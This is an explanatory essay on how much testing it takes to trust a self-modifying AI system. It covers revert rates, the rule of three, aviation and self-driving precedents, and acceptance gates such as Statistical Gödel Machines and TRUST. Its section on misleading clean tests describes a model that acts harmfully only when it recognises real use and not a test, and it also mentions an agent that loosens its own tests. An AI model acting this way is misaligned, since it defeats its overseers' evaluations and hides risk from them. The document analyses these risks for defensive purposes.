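Do bad changes become more common when AI writes most of the code? *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). The monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

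One sign of failure is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period. He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a person's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People have to notice a problem before they can revert it, so a steady revert rate might mean that quality held up or that people noticed fewer problems. He and colleagues add that the changes labelled as AI-written may have been the safer ones, and that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.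 They claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Even if the share of bad changes stays the same, more changes mean more bad ones. The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, so a constant failure rate would have produced about three times as many failures a month. He and colleagues estimate that pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8 and reverts per developer by a factor of 1.4, so each change was less likely to be reverted, but developers still had more reverts to deal with.

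### Why none of these rates can serve as p

A harmful candidate does damage only if it gets past the acceptance gate. Let h be the probability that a candidate contains a fault that would cause a critical failure if adopted. With detection coverage c, the probability of a critical failure per cycle is

p = h(1 − c).

If one candidate in a thousand contains such a fault and the tests catch 99 per cent of these faults, p is one in 100,000. The tests would have to catch 99.9 per cent to lower p to one in a million with the same candidates.

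The Darwin Gödel Machine figures cover candidates before the gate. Nearly half had a fault that would have stopped further self-modification, but that fault is easy to detect, so c was close to 100 per cent and the contribution to p was close to zero. The withdrawn updates had passed the gate, which shows that c is below 100 per cent even at companies that test extensively. Calculating c would also require the number of harmful candidates the companies caught, which they have not published.

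The rates also use different units. Gödel Agent's 4 per cent is a rate per run, and converting it to a rate per iteration required guessing how long the runs were. The GPT-4o update combined many adjustments into one release, while the median pull request at the company that He and colleagues studied was 61 lines long by April 2026. Using such rates in (1 − p)^N requires first deciding how many cycles a run, a release or a pull request represents.

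Most of the failures were also reversible, or at least developers could restore a working system. Gödel Agent's terminations come closest to critical failures, because the agent's own edits ended the improvement process. But they happened in an experiment, where a researcher could restart the program from the original code. If a system running unattended had made the same edit and overwritten its only working copy, the process would have ended permanently.

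All of these counts include only failures that someone noticed. A coding agent that could still edit code but had loosened its own tests would be among the 51.3 per cent that passed. Such silent failures may not become rarer as crashes do, because a better programmer makes fewer obvious mistakes but also writes code in which the remaining ones are harder to see. None of these studies measured both rates, so a decline in ordinary failures is only weak evidence that p is declining.

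## How much testing does it take to show that critical failures are rare?

The formula p = h(1 − c) assumes that a harmful fault always does damage after adoption. Many faults do damage only occasionally, so two probabilities matter: h, the chance that a modification contains such a fault, and λ, the chance that the modified version fails critically in any one run. For example, an edit might make an agent delete a user's files whenever a folder name contains a rare character. A programmer might make such a mistake in one edit out of a thousand, and the mistake might then do damage in one run out of a million.

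Running one candidate many times gives evidence about its λ but almost none about h, which describes the whole stream of modifications. To estimate h, developers have to examine many modifications, each closely enough to tell whether it was faulty.

Detection coverage, c, depends on λ too. A fault that occurs once in a thousand runs has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 test runs, while a fault that occurs once in a million runs has only a 0.3 per cent chance.

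### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs a candidate n times and sees no critical failure. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, a version with failure rate λ gets through all n with probability (1 − λ)^n, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. The usual standard is 95 per cent confidence, which means that a version with a failure rate of λ or worse would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so

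n ≈ 3/λ.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse, so n clean runs support the claim that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Failure rate per run to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (10^-3) | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in a million (10^-6) | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion (10^-9) | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

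A candidate's true failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to be likely to pass. At half the limit, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3/λ runs without a failure, and at a tenth of the limit it has a 74 per cent chance. If a critical failure occurs, the developer will normally repair the fault, which creates a new version, and the count of failure-free runs starts again from zero.

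The 95 per cent describes the test, not the probability that a passing version is safe. If nearly every candidate were dangerous, most of those that passed would be dangerous too.

### From one version to a whole sequence

Let m be a version's operating exposure, counted in runs. A version with failure rate λ has a chance of about λm of failing critically before its successor takes over. To keep the total risk over N cycles within the budget δ, the developer can allow each version a risk of δ/N, so λ must be at most δ/(Nm). The rule of three then gives

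n ≈ 3Nm/δ.

Each version therefore needs 3N/δ failure-free test runs for every real run it will have. With N = 100 cycles and a total risk of δ = 1 per cent, that is 30,000 test runs per real run. An agent that edits its harness after every 200 tasks needs six million test tasks per version. A model that will have a billion conversations before it is replaced needs 30 trillion test conversations.

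The total amount of testing for the whole sequence grows with the square of the number of cycles, because there are more versions to test and each has a smaller allowance. The agent's 100 versions would need 600 million test tasks for 20,000 real tasks. Replacing versions sooner also increases the total. If the developer doubles the number of versions but keeps the total number of real runs the same, each version does half as many real runs but also has half the allowance. Each version then needs as much testing as before, so the total doubles.

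The tests described so far give 95 per cent confidence in each version separately. If 100 candidates were all exactly at the limit, about five would pass by luck. To be 95 per cent confident that every adopted version meets the limit, the developer can divide the 5 per cent chance of error equally among the N tests. The factor of 3, which is approximately ln 20, then becomes ln(20N).

| Cycles (N) | Test runs per real run, 95% confidence in each version | Test runs per real run, 95% confidence in all versions together |
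|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 5,300 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 76,000 |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 990,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 million | 12 million |

*Both columns assume a total risk budget of 1 per cent.*

A developer who cares only about the total risk, and doesn't need to be confident about each version, can test less. A fault causes harm only if the tests miss it and it then occurs in use. For a version with failure rate λ, the probability of this is about e^(−λn) × λm, which peaks at about 0.37m/n when λ is 1/n. Keeping it below δ/N takes about 0.37Nm/δ test runs. For 100 cycles and a total risk of 1 per cent, that is 3,700 times each version's operating exposure. This calculation requires that N include the candidates that fail their tests and that the acceptance gate reject a candidate after a single critical failure.

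That figure allows for the worst case, in which every candidate has a fault of the size that requires the most testing. If only a fraction h of candidates can fail critically, the requirement shrinks in proportion. With h at 1 per cent, it falls from 3,700 to 37, which many developers could manage. Much of the dispute over how severely testing limits self-improvement is therefore about h, which developers cannot measure by testing a single version.

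### Precedents from aircraft and self-driving cars

Civil aviation has long required critical systems to have fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it looks. If a system just meets the requirement, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is still about 0.1 (assuming each aircraft flies roughly nine hours a day). An aircraft has many critical systems, so a looser requirement for each would soon lead to an accident.

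Showing by testing that software meets the requirement can take centuries. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, so 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence requires a test three times as long with no failures, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

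Repairing a program during testing does not remove the need for very long tests, because each remaining bug takes longer to find than the one before. Butler and Finelli estimated how long using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first bugs. Assuming that this trend would continue indefinitely, they found that the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after the removal of 23 bugs, but that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to find at ten inputs a second. For the experiment's five other programs, the times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

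Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of execution.

Redundancy does not easily reduce the amount of testing needed either. If three programs vote and each fails independently once in a million executions, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programs that different teams write for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Showing that shared failures are rare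 enough takes as long as testing the whole system. Copies of one AI model, or models with much the same training, seem even less likely to fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics to estimate how likely a system is to keep working after a test without failures. In this approach, an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that the system survives a further time t after a failure-free test of length t0 is t0/(t0 + t). For this observer, a thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion failure-free hours of testing.

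The same formula applies to a sequence of modifications. After n test runs without a failure, the chance of a failure during m real runs is m/(n + m). Keeping that chance below δ/N takes about N/δ times as many test runs as real ones, which is 10,000 times as many when N is 100 cycles and δ is 1 per cent. The three methods give 3,700, 10,000 and 30,000 because they calculate slightly different things, but the amount of testing required grows in the same way in all of them.

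Self-driving cars are the best-known modern case. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

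That is the easiest case, since it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. If the cars really are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, having an 80 per cent chance of proving it at the usual level of confidence would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. For a 5 per cent improvement, it would take 215 billion miles. Common failures are much easier to measure. Two months of driving without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do.

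All these calculations apply to a system that stays the same during the test. A self-modifying AI changes, and so does a car whose maker updates its software. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of improving software assume every repair works, although there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They think the only way to become confident that a repair added no new fault is to run the repaired software for a long time.

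Very reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to know beforehand which systems will do so well. Aviation's guidelines for certifying software therefore set no numerical requirement for software errors and relied on good engineering practice instead. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, though according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. A developer of self-modifying AI could likewise adopt versions without statistical proof of their safety. Those versions might be safe, but the developer could not claim to know that the total risk is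 within the budget.

### Using the incumbent's record

We usually know something about a candidate before testing it. It may share nearly all its code with an incumbent that has done millions of runs without a critical failure, and ignoring those runs seems wasteful.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, examined how much an old system's record can support confidence in its replacement. In their simplest case, engineers know the old system's failure rate and have some confidence that the new one is no worse. Suppose the old system fails once in a million runs and the developers are 99 per cent confident that the new one is at least as reliable. Before any testing, the new system's expected failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, because the remaining doubt includes the possibility that it fails every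 time.

A short test greatly lowers the expected failure rate because it quickly rules out a candidate that fails every time. After 1,000 clean runs, the same cautious method gives an expected failure rate of at most 4.7 in a million. Without the incumbent's record, the rate after the same test would be about one in a thousand, and lowering it to 4.7 in a million would take some 200,000 more clean runs.

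The benefit depends almost entirely on the 99 per cent. A developer who took Capers Jones's 7 per cent rate of faulty repairs as the measure of doubt would have 93 per cent confidence in a candidate, and the figure after 1,000 clean runs would be about 28 in a million instead of 4.7. (Most new defects could not cause a critical failure, so this may be too pessimistic.)

Past success justifies high confidence only slowly. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all of its s previous uses. For an observer with no other knowledge, the chance that it succeeds next time is (s + 1)/(s + 2). Reaching 99 per cent therefore takes 98 successes, and each must be a real success, meaning that the product met its reliability target. Silent failures would make the count too high. The new use must also resemble the old ones, and no one has a good measure of how similar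 two pieces of software are. An agent's hundredth small edit to a prompt may well resemble the previous 99, but a laboratory's next model may use a new training method and have new capabilities.

Littlewood and colleagues show that a developer who is certain the candidate is no worse than the incumbent can still overestimate its safety by reusing the prior belief about the incumbent's failure rate. Suppose the incumbent was equally likely to be perfect or to fail in one run out of ten. If the same belief is applied to the candidate, a hundred clean runs practically rule out the second possibility. But the candidate might fail in one run out of a hundred where the incumbent would have failed in one out of ten. It would then have a 37 per cent chance of passing the same test, because the improvement made the fault rarer and so harder to detect. The candidate's expected failure rate after passing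 is about a thousand times as high as the copied belief implies.

Records can also lack important details. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger, but a log may record only that it failed. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when engineers try to use them cautiously. An agent's log could similarly record that a task failed without showing whether the agent gave up or deleted a database.

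Salako and Muhammad also describe recent work on releasing self-driving cars in stages. A small fleet drives first, and its safe miles justify a larger one. For self-modifying AI, this would mean giving each new version little to do until it has a longer record of safe runs. But the early runs are real use, so any critical failure among them counts against the budget.

### Looking for failures where they are likely

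Most test runs are uneventful, so a developer could need far fewer of them by testing mainly in dangerous conditions. In importance sampling, the tester makes rare situations common in the tests, then corrects the result for how often they really occur.

Suppose an agent can fail critically only when it has permission to delete backups, and it has that permission in one run out of 10,000. Its overall failure rate is then below one in a million if it fails in less than 1 per cent of those runs. By the rule of three, a developer can show this with 300 failure-free tests in which the agent has the permission, instead of three million tests across all runs.

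The saving depends on how often the situation occurs and on critical failures happening nowhere else, and the 300 tests cannot check either. If agents have that permission in one run out of 1,000, the same tests support a weaker limit of one in 100,000. If a fault can also strike during an ordinary software installation, the tests put no limit on that risk. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need detailed failure data, fully specified prior beliefs or a simulation that engineers have validated. The method therefore works best for dangers that developers have already identified, and silent failures often go unidentified.

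Simulation also makes each test cheaper. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. RAND's easiest case requires 275 million miles. The road miles were 7 per cent of that, and the simulated miles were 36 times as many. The value of the simulated miles as evidence depends on how closely the simulator matches real roads, particularly in the rare events that kill people. Tests of software agents can be more realistic, because a copy of a computer system can be much closer to the original than a simulated street is to a real one, although the people an agent deals with are harder to copy.

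### Limiting the size of a change

Engineers in other fields often build trust in a machine by changing as little as possible. They replace one weak part, test the new part thoroughly and infer that the whole machine has improved. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. Even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the load to another that cannot bear it. They report that the reliability of some large software systems eventually stops improving because a further repair is as likely to do harm as good.

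An edit to one tool in a harness may meet the condition for separate testing if the tool has few connections to the rest of the harness. Retraining a model does not meet it, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows the risk of testing such changes separately.

Splitting each modification into ten smaller changes means ten times as many cycles, so it reduces testing only if each small change is less than a tenth as likely as the large one to contain a critical fault.

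It may be more useful to limit what a change can affect. If only 100 of an agent's 10,000 edits could cause a critical failure, N is 100, provided there is a barrier that the other 9,900 edits cannot weaken. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests a similar approach for cars. A subsystem that only brings the car to a safe stop can be simple and avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods and start road tests with more confidence. Britain's nuclear industry has also avoided relying on ultra-reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needs separate safety mechanisms as well. The equivalent for a self-modifying AI would be a small, fixed component outside the system's control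 that can block the most harmful actions, but the main difficulty is listing those actions in advance.

### When clean tests are misleading

Computers are now fast enough to make some very long tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that this had eased the problem. But they wrote that as the number of tests stops being the obstacle, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging the results can be trusted. They added that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although others had attributed one to them.

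Tests provide evidence only about the kinds of situations they represent. If a test suite represents 99.9 per cent of the situations a version will meet, three million clean runs may show that the failure rate in those situations is below one in a million. But the version might fail every time in the remaining 0.1 per cent, so the developer can guarantee only that the overall rate is below about one in a thousand. Another billion tests from the same suite would not improve that guarantee. Self-improvement makes gaps in the tests more likely, because people give a more capable version harder tasks and more access than its predecessor had, and tests based on the predecessor's work will not include these new conditions.

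The rule of three also assumes that test runs are independent. A developer might produce three million tests by varying the names and numbers in 3,000 basic tasks. If a fault depends only on the kind of task and not on those details, the three million tests are no more informative than 3,000, and they rule out only failure rates above one in a thousand, not above one in a million. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to include doubt about independence in the calculation, which gives a weaker but safer claim.

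A person or program also has to recognise critical failures when they happen. If this judge misses half of them at random, doubling the number of tests makes up for it, but no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the judge never notices. When an AI system helps to write its own tests or judge its own results, the same misunderstanding could both cause a fault and hide it.

Unlike aircraft software, a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Invented company names, unusually tidy files or a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave can reveal that a task is a test. Recognition is a problem only if the model's behaviour depends on whether it takes the situation to be real. That could happen without any plan to deceive, since training on test-like examples could teach a model to be careful only in situations that resemble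 them.

Testing could miss critical failures if a version can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a version does something critically harmful in one real run out of a thousand, but never when it recognises a test, and it mistakes one test in a hundred for real use. Its failure rate during testing is then one in 100,000. A developer who ran the usual 3,000 tests would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing no failures and wrongly concluding that the true rate is below one in a thousand. Detecting the problem with 95 per cent probability would take about 300,000 tests, and no number would be enough if the version always recognised tests.

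The developer could correct for this if they knew the recognition rate, but a model may recognise a test without its output showing it. The rate can also change from one version to the next. A more capable candidate may detect clues that the incumbent missed, so a test that worked on the incumbent can fail on the candidate. More realistic tests help, especially those built from records of real work. Observing a version in real use is the surest way to learn how it behaves there, but by then the developer has already taken the risk that the tests were supposed to measure.

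## Can acceptance tests bound the errors of a whole sequence?

Developers usually test whether a candidate scores better than the incumbent on average, which takes far fewer runs than showing that critical failures are rare. Any such test is sometimes wrong, and a self-improving system relies on one in every cycle. False acceptances can therefore compound, as critical failures do, unless the test accounts for the number of cycles.

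The simplest gate adopts any candidate that beats the incumbent on a fixed set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this gate is wrong. Small language models solved school mathematics problems, and in each round another model proposed one change to their instructions. The gate compared scores on the same 40 problems each time, and ZayxShawn checked its decisions on 120 others.

In some runs the initial instructions included a harmful line, so removing it was a real improvement. The gate adopted three or more changes per run on average, and 30 to 42 per cent of them were false acceptances. In other runs the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The gate still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of them were false acceptances. The weakest model finished 4.9 points worse than it began. With so many comparisons on so few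 problems, some worthless candidates pass by chance.

PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn proposes instead, runs the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks and ignores the tasks on which both succeed or both fail. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets half of the current total on the candidate at each remaining task, so the money grows by half if the candidate wins and shrinks by half if it loses. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the money is a supermartingale, like the risk score in the LessWrong debate, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most one in 20. PACE adopts the candidate when the money reaches 20 units, which takes at least eight wins. It can check the total after every task and stop early without weakening this guarantee.

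PACE adopted only the real improvement in the runs with a harmful line, and adopted less than one change per run on average when there was no large improvement to find.

But the 5 per cent limit applies to each candidate separately, so across 100 worthless candidates the chance of at least one false acceptance can exceed 99 per cent. ZayxShawn states that the guarantee does not cover a whole run.

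### One error budget for all attempts

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) presents a way to limit the probability that a process *ever* makes a false acceptance. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. A Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof.

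The developer chooses an error budget δ, such as 5 per cent, for the whole life of the system. It resembles the risk budget for critical failures, but it covers every candidate that fails to improve the average score, and most of those do no serious harm. Each attempt to adopt a candidate then follows the same steps:

1. *Propose.* The system generates candidates by any method and may screen them on development tasks.
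2. *Freeze.* It selects one candidate and fixes both versions, the scoring rule, the way of sampling tasks and the statistical test.
3. *Reserve.* It numbers the attempt k and sets aside part of the budget, α_k, before seeing any results.
4. *Test.* It runs both versions on newly sampled tasks and records the difference in score on each.
5. *Adopt or retain.* It adopts the candidate if the test passes at level α_k, which a candidate that is no better has at most an α_k chance of doing. Otherwise the incumbent stays.

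Each attempt uses up its α_k whatever the result, and restarting the program must not reset the count. Otherwise a system could keep retesting a worthless candidate until it passed by chance.

One way to divide the budget is α_k = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ at 5 per cent, the first attempt gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the total never exceeds δ, and nobody has to know in advance how many attempts there will be.

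The probability of ever making a false acceptance is at most δ, provided each test is valid at its own level given everything that happened before it. The proof of this theorem starts with a single attempt k. Once the system has frozen both versions, whether the candidate is better on average is fixed, though unknown. If it isn't better, the test passes it with probability at most α_k, so the chance of a false acceptance at attempt k is at most α_k. As with critical failures, the total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks (the union bound), and the α_k sum to at most δ.

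The bound holds even though the attempts are not independent, since each candidate depends on which earlier ones the system adopted.

With a 5 per cent budget, there is therefore at least a 95 per cent chance that every adopted change is a real improvement and the true average score never falls. This partly answers Yampolskiy's worry about errors building up over generations, at least for errors that lower the score. The guarantee requires the scoring rule and the mix of tasks to stay the same. Wu and colleagues also assume that no candidate can alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. The theorem does not guarantee progress, since a gate that rejects every change also satisfies it.

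### How many tests the guarantee takes

Suppose each task has a score between 0 and 1. Let μ be the candidate's true gain in average score, and β the chance of missing that gain that the developer will accept. Wu and colleagues show that a simple test needs no more than about

n = (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

paired runs. The table applies this formula with a 5 per cent budget and an 80 per cent chance of adopting a candidate that is really better.

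| Attempt (k) | Share of the budget (α_k) | Pairs for a 2-point gain | Pairs for a 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 51,000 | 203,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 82,000 | 327,000 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 113,000 | 454,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 144,000 | 577,000 |

The thousandth attempt needs less than three times as many pairs as the first, because the number of pairs depends on α_k only through its logarithm. The size of the gain matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of pairs needed.

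Extra cycles require much more testing when the aim is to rule out critical failures, because the tests then have to detect ever rarer events. Here the developer tests for a gain of the same size every time and only needs to be more certain of it.

The formula also gives a worst-case figure, because it allows for two versions that disagree on every task. If they disagree on only 10 per cent of tasks, an ordinary paired test needs about 2,000 pairs to detect a 2-point gain at the first attempt and about 4,300 at the tenth.

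For a system that retrains models, the amount of testing needed depends on what the developer wants to certify. A developer can certify a single trained model by running it on many tasks. Certifying a training method is much harder, because each observation is a pair of complete training runs. In an older image-classification experiment by Wu and colleagues, 25 such pairs showed an average gain of 2.35 points. With so few pairs, a lower limit on the gain was about minus 80 points, and the revised paper does not count the result as a certified improvement.

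### Results with the Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a problem small enough for them to know the true answer. A program calculated the areas under 36 mathematical curves, and its score was the share of areas it got right to within a set tolerance. Each modification changed how finely the program divided the curves, with seven settings to choose from. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds and compared four gates, with these results at the looser of two tolerances:

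| Gate | Runs with any false acceptance | Average final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screen on eight tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then a separate 5% test for each candidate | none observed | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| SGM (screen, then tests that share a 5% budget) | none observed | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | none | 47.2% | 0 |

SGM used 8.9 times as many evaluations as the quick screen alone and scored less than two points higher. Although there were no false acceptances in 2,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent of runs. Separate tests did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so this experiment shows no benefit from the shared budget. At the stricter tolerance, even the quick screen made no false acceptances, and it matched SGM's score with less than a third of the evaluations.

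The shared budget did reduce false acceptances in a second set of simulations, where candidates had randomly chosen gains and losses. Between 3.4 and 4.0 per cent of runs included a false acceptance with separate tests, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 per cent with SGM. But almost all the false acceptances that SGM avoided were of changes that had no effect. Even with separate tests, at most one run in 2,000 adopted a harmful change.

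SGM also rejected more good candidates. When the available gains were small, it adopted about 0.3 real improvements per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests. This was partly because Wu and colleagues capped each test at 512 observations, which is usually too few for a small gain to pass at a strict level. At the tenth attempt, a gain of 0.1 had a 4.6 per cent chance of passing, and no test with the same cap could have given it more than a 14.6 per cent chance. A developer who uses a strict gate may therefore miss many real improvements to avoid a few harmless mistakes.

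Their most realistic experiment retrained an image classifier, but only twice. Each time, the gate compared the candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 photographs. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate, and the gate adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better in development tests, but in the gate's comparison only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the incumbent was right on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent. On 12,804 other photographs, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points more accurate, so rejecting it gave up very little accuracy.

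Training and development tests took about four hours on one graphics card, while the two comparisons took about a minute in total. Testing average accuracy adds little time when each test takes a fraction of a second. But if each test task took an agent an hour, running 51,000 pairs would take about 100,000 machine-hours.

### Limiting the share of bad adoptions

A developer may accept a few bad changes if most are good. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST, which limits the expected share of adopted changes that are bad. A change counts as bad only if it lowers the true average score by at least a margin the developer chooses.

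TRUST allows looser tests as the system adopts more changes. If the system has adopted R changes, testing the next candidate at level α uses α/(R + 1) of the budget. Suppose the developer allows a bad share of 30 per cent and divides it equally over 30 rounds, so each round can use one percentage point. The gate then tests the first candidate at a level of 1 per cent, and after nine adoptions it can test at 10 per cent.

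This keeps the expected share of bad changes among those adopted within the budget. If the next change is bad and the gate adopts it, at least R + 1 changes will have been adopted by the end, so the mistake adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share. The chance of the mistake is at most α, so its expected contribution is at most α/(R + 1), which is the amount the round deducts from the budget. The deductions from all rounds add up to no more than the budget.

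A language model takes in each candidate and the history of earlier ones, then decides how much of the budget to allocate to the test. If it allocates the budget badly, the system may miss improvements, but the limit on bad changes still holds.

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on agents that edited their own harnesses. They tested six combinations of three benchmarks and two language models, with five runs of each combination and 30 rounds per run. The table shows averages over all six combinations and counts every adopted change that was not an improvement, however small the loss.

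| Gate | Share of adopted changes that were not improvements | Average final gain (points) | Average largest drop during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt any higher score | 45.59% | 23.6 | 5.0 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 | 0.05 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | none (three adoptions in 30 runs) | 2.8 | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | none (no adoptions) | 0 | 0 |

The two versions of SGM did badly because they had only 200 validation tasks. With 200 pairs and a 5 per cent error budget, the simple test behind the sample-size formula requires a measured gain of 19 points on the first attempt and 28 points on the tenth. A strict error budget can stop self-improvement entirely when test tasks are scarce.

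Nearly half of the candidates that the simplest gate adopted were not improvements, yet it finished only about one point behind TRUST. It adopted about half of the real improvements, while TRUST adopted about one in seven. False acceptances matter less when each lowers the score by a few points and later rounds can make up the loss.

TRUST's measured results are much better than its guarantee. With the settings Gao and colleagues chose, the theorem guarantees only that, in expectation, no more than 30 per cent of adopted changes lose 10 points or more. The measured 2.78 per cent is an average over 30 runs and might not hold for other tasks.

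The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same 200 tasks in every round. Later candidates can adapt to tasks that influenced earlier decisions, which makes their scores too high. The developer must choose the size of the correction, and Gao and colleagues do not say how to estimate it from data. On one benchmark, 23 per cent of adopted changes were not improvements with no correction, compared with 10 per cent with their usual correction and none with a correction three times as large.

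SGM, by contrast, can reuse a fixed pool of tasks any number of times, provided it makes new random draws for each attempt. The result is valid for that pool, but a system that gradually learns the pool could raise its score there without improving at other tasks.

### Small losses that add up

If each test tolerates a small loss, the losses can add up to an unacceptable one. In drug trials, researchers call this bio-creep. They show that each new drug is not much worse than the previous one, but after several generations the latest may be much worse than the original.

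*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied bio-creep in medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update such software without a new review each time, if they followed rules agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated a diagnostic program with a sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) and a specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) of about 79 per cent each. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. The gate accepted an update if it improved one measure and showed a loss of less than five points on the other.

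When the gate compared each update only with the latest approved version, about nine updates passed on average, and both measures fell to about 72 per cent even though no single update broke the rule. When each update had to pass against every previously approved version, about one passed, and both measures stayed at about 78 per cent.

Comparing each update only with the original version doesn't solve the problem either. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. A gate that compared updates only with the original allowed later gains to be lost, and both measures ended at 75 per cent. They ended at 80 per cent when the gate compared each update with all approved versions.

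SGM avoids bio-creep on its chosen score by requiring every change to be an improvement. TRUST does not rule out bio-creep, because it tolerates losses and compares each candidate only with the current version. The drops that Gao and colleagues measured were tiny, but their runs lasted only 30 rounds. An agent that edits its harness ten thousand times would have far more opportunity to drift. Its developers could keep some earlier versions and test each candidate against them as well, though this would require more test runs.

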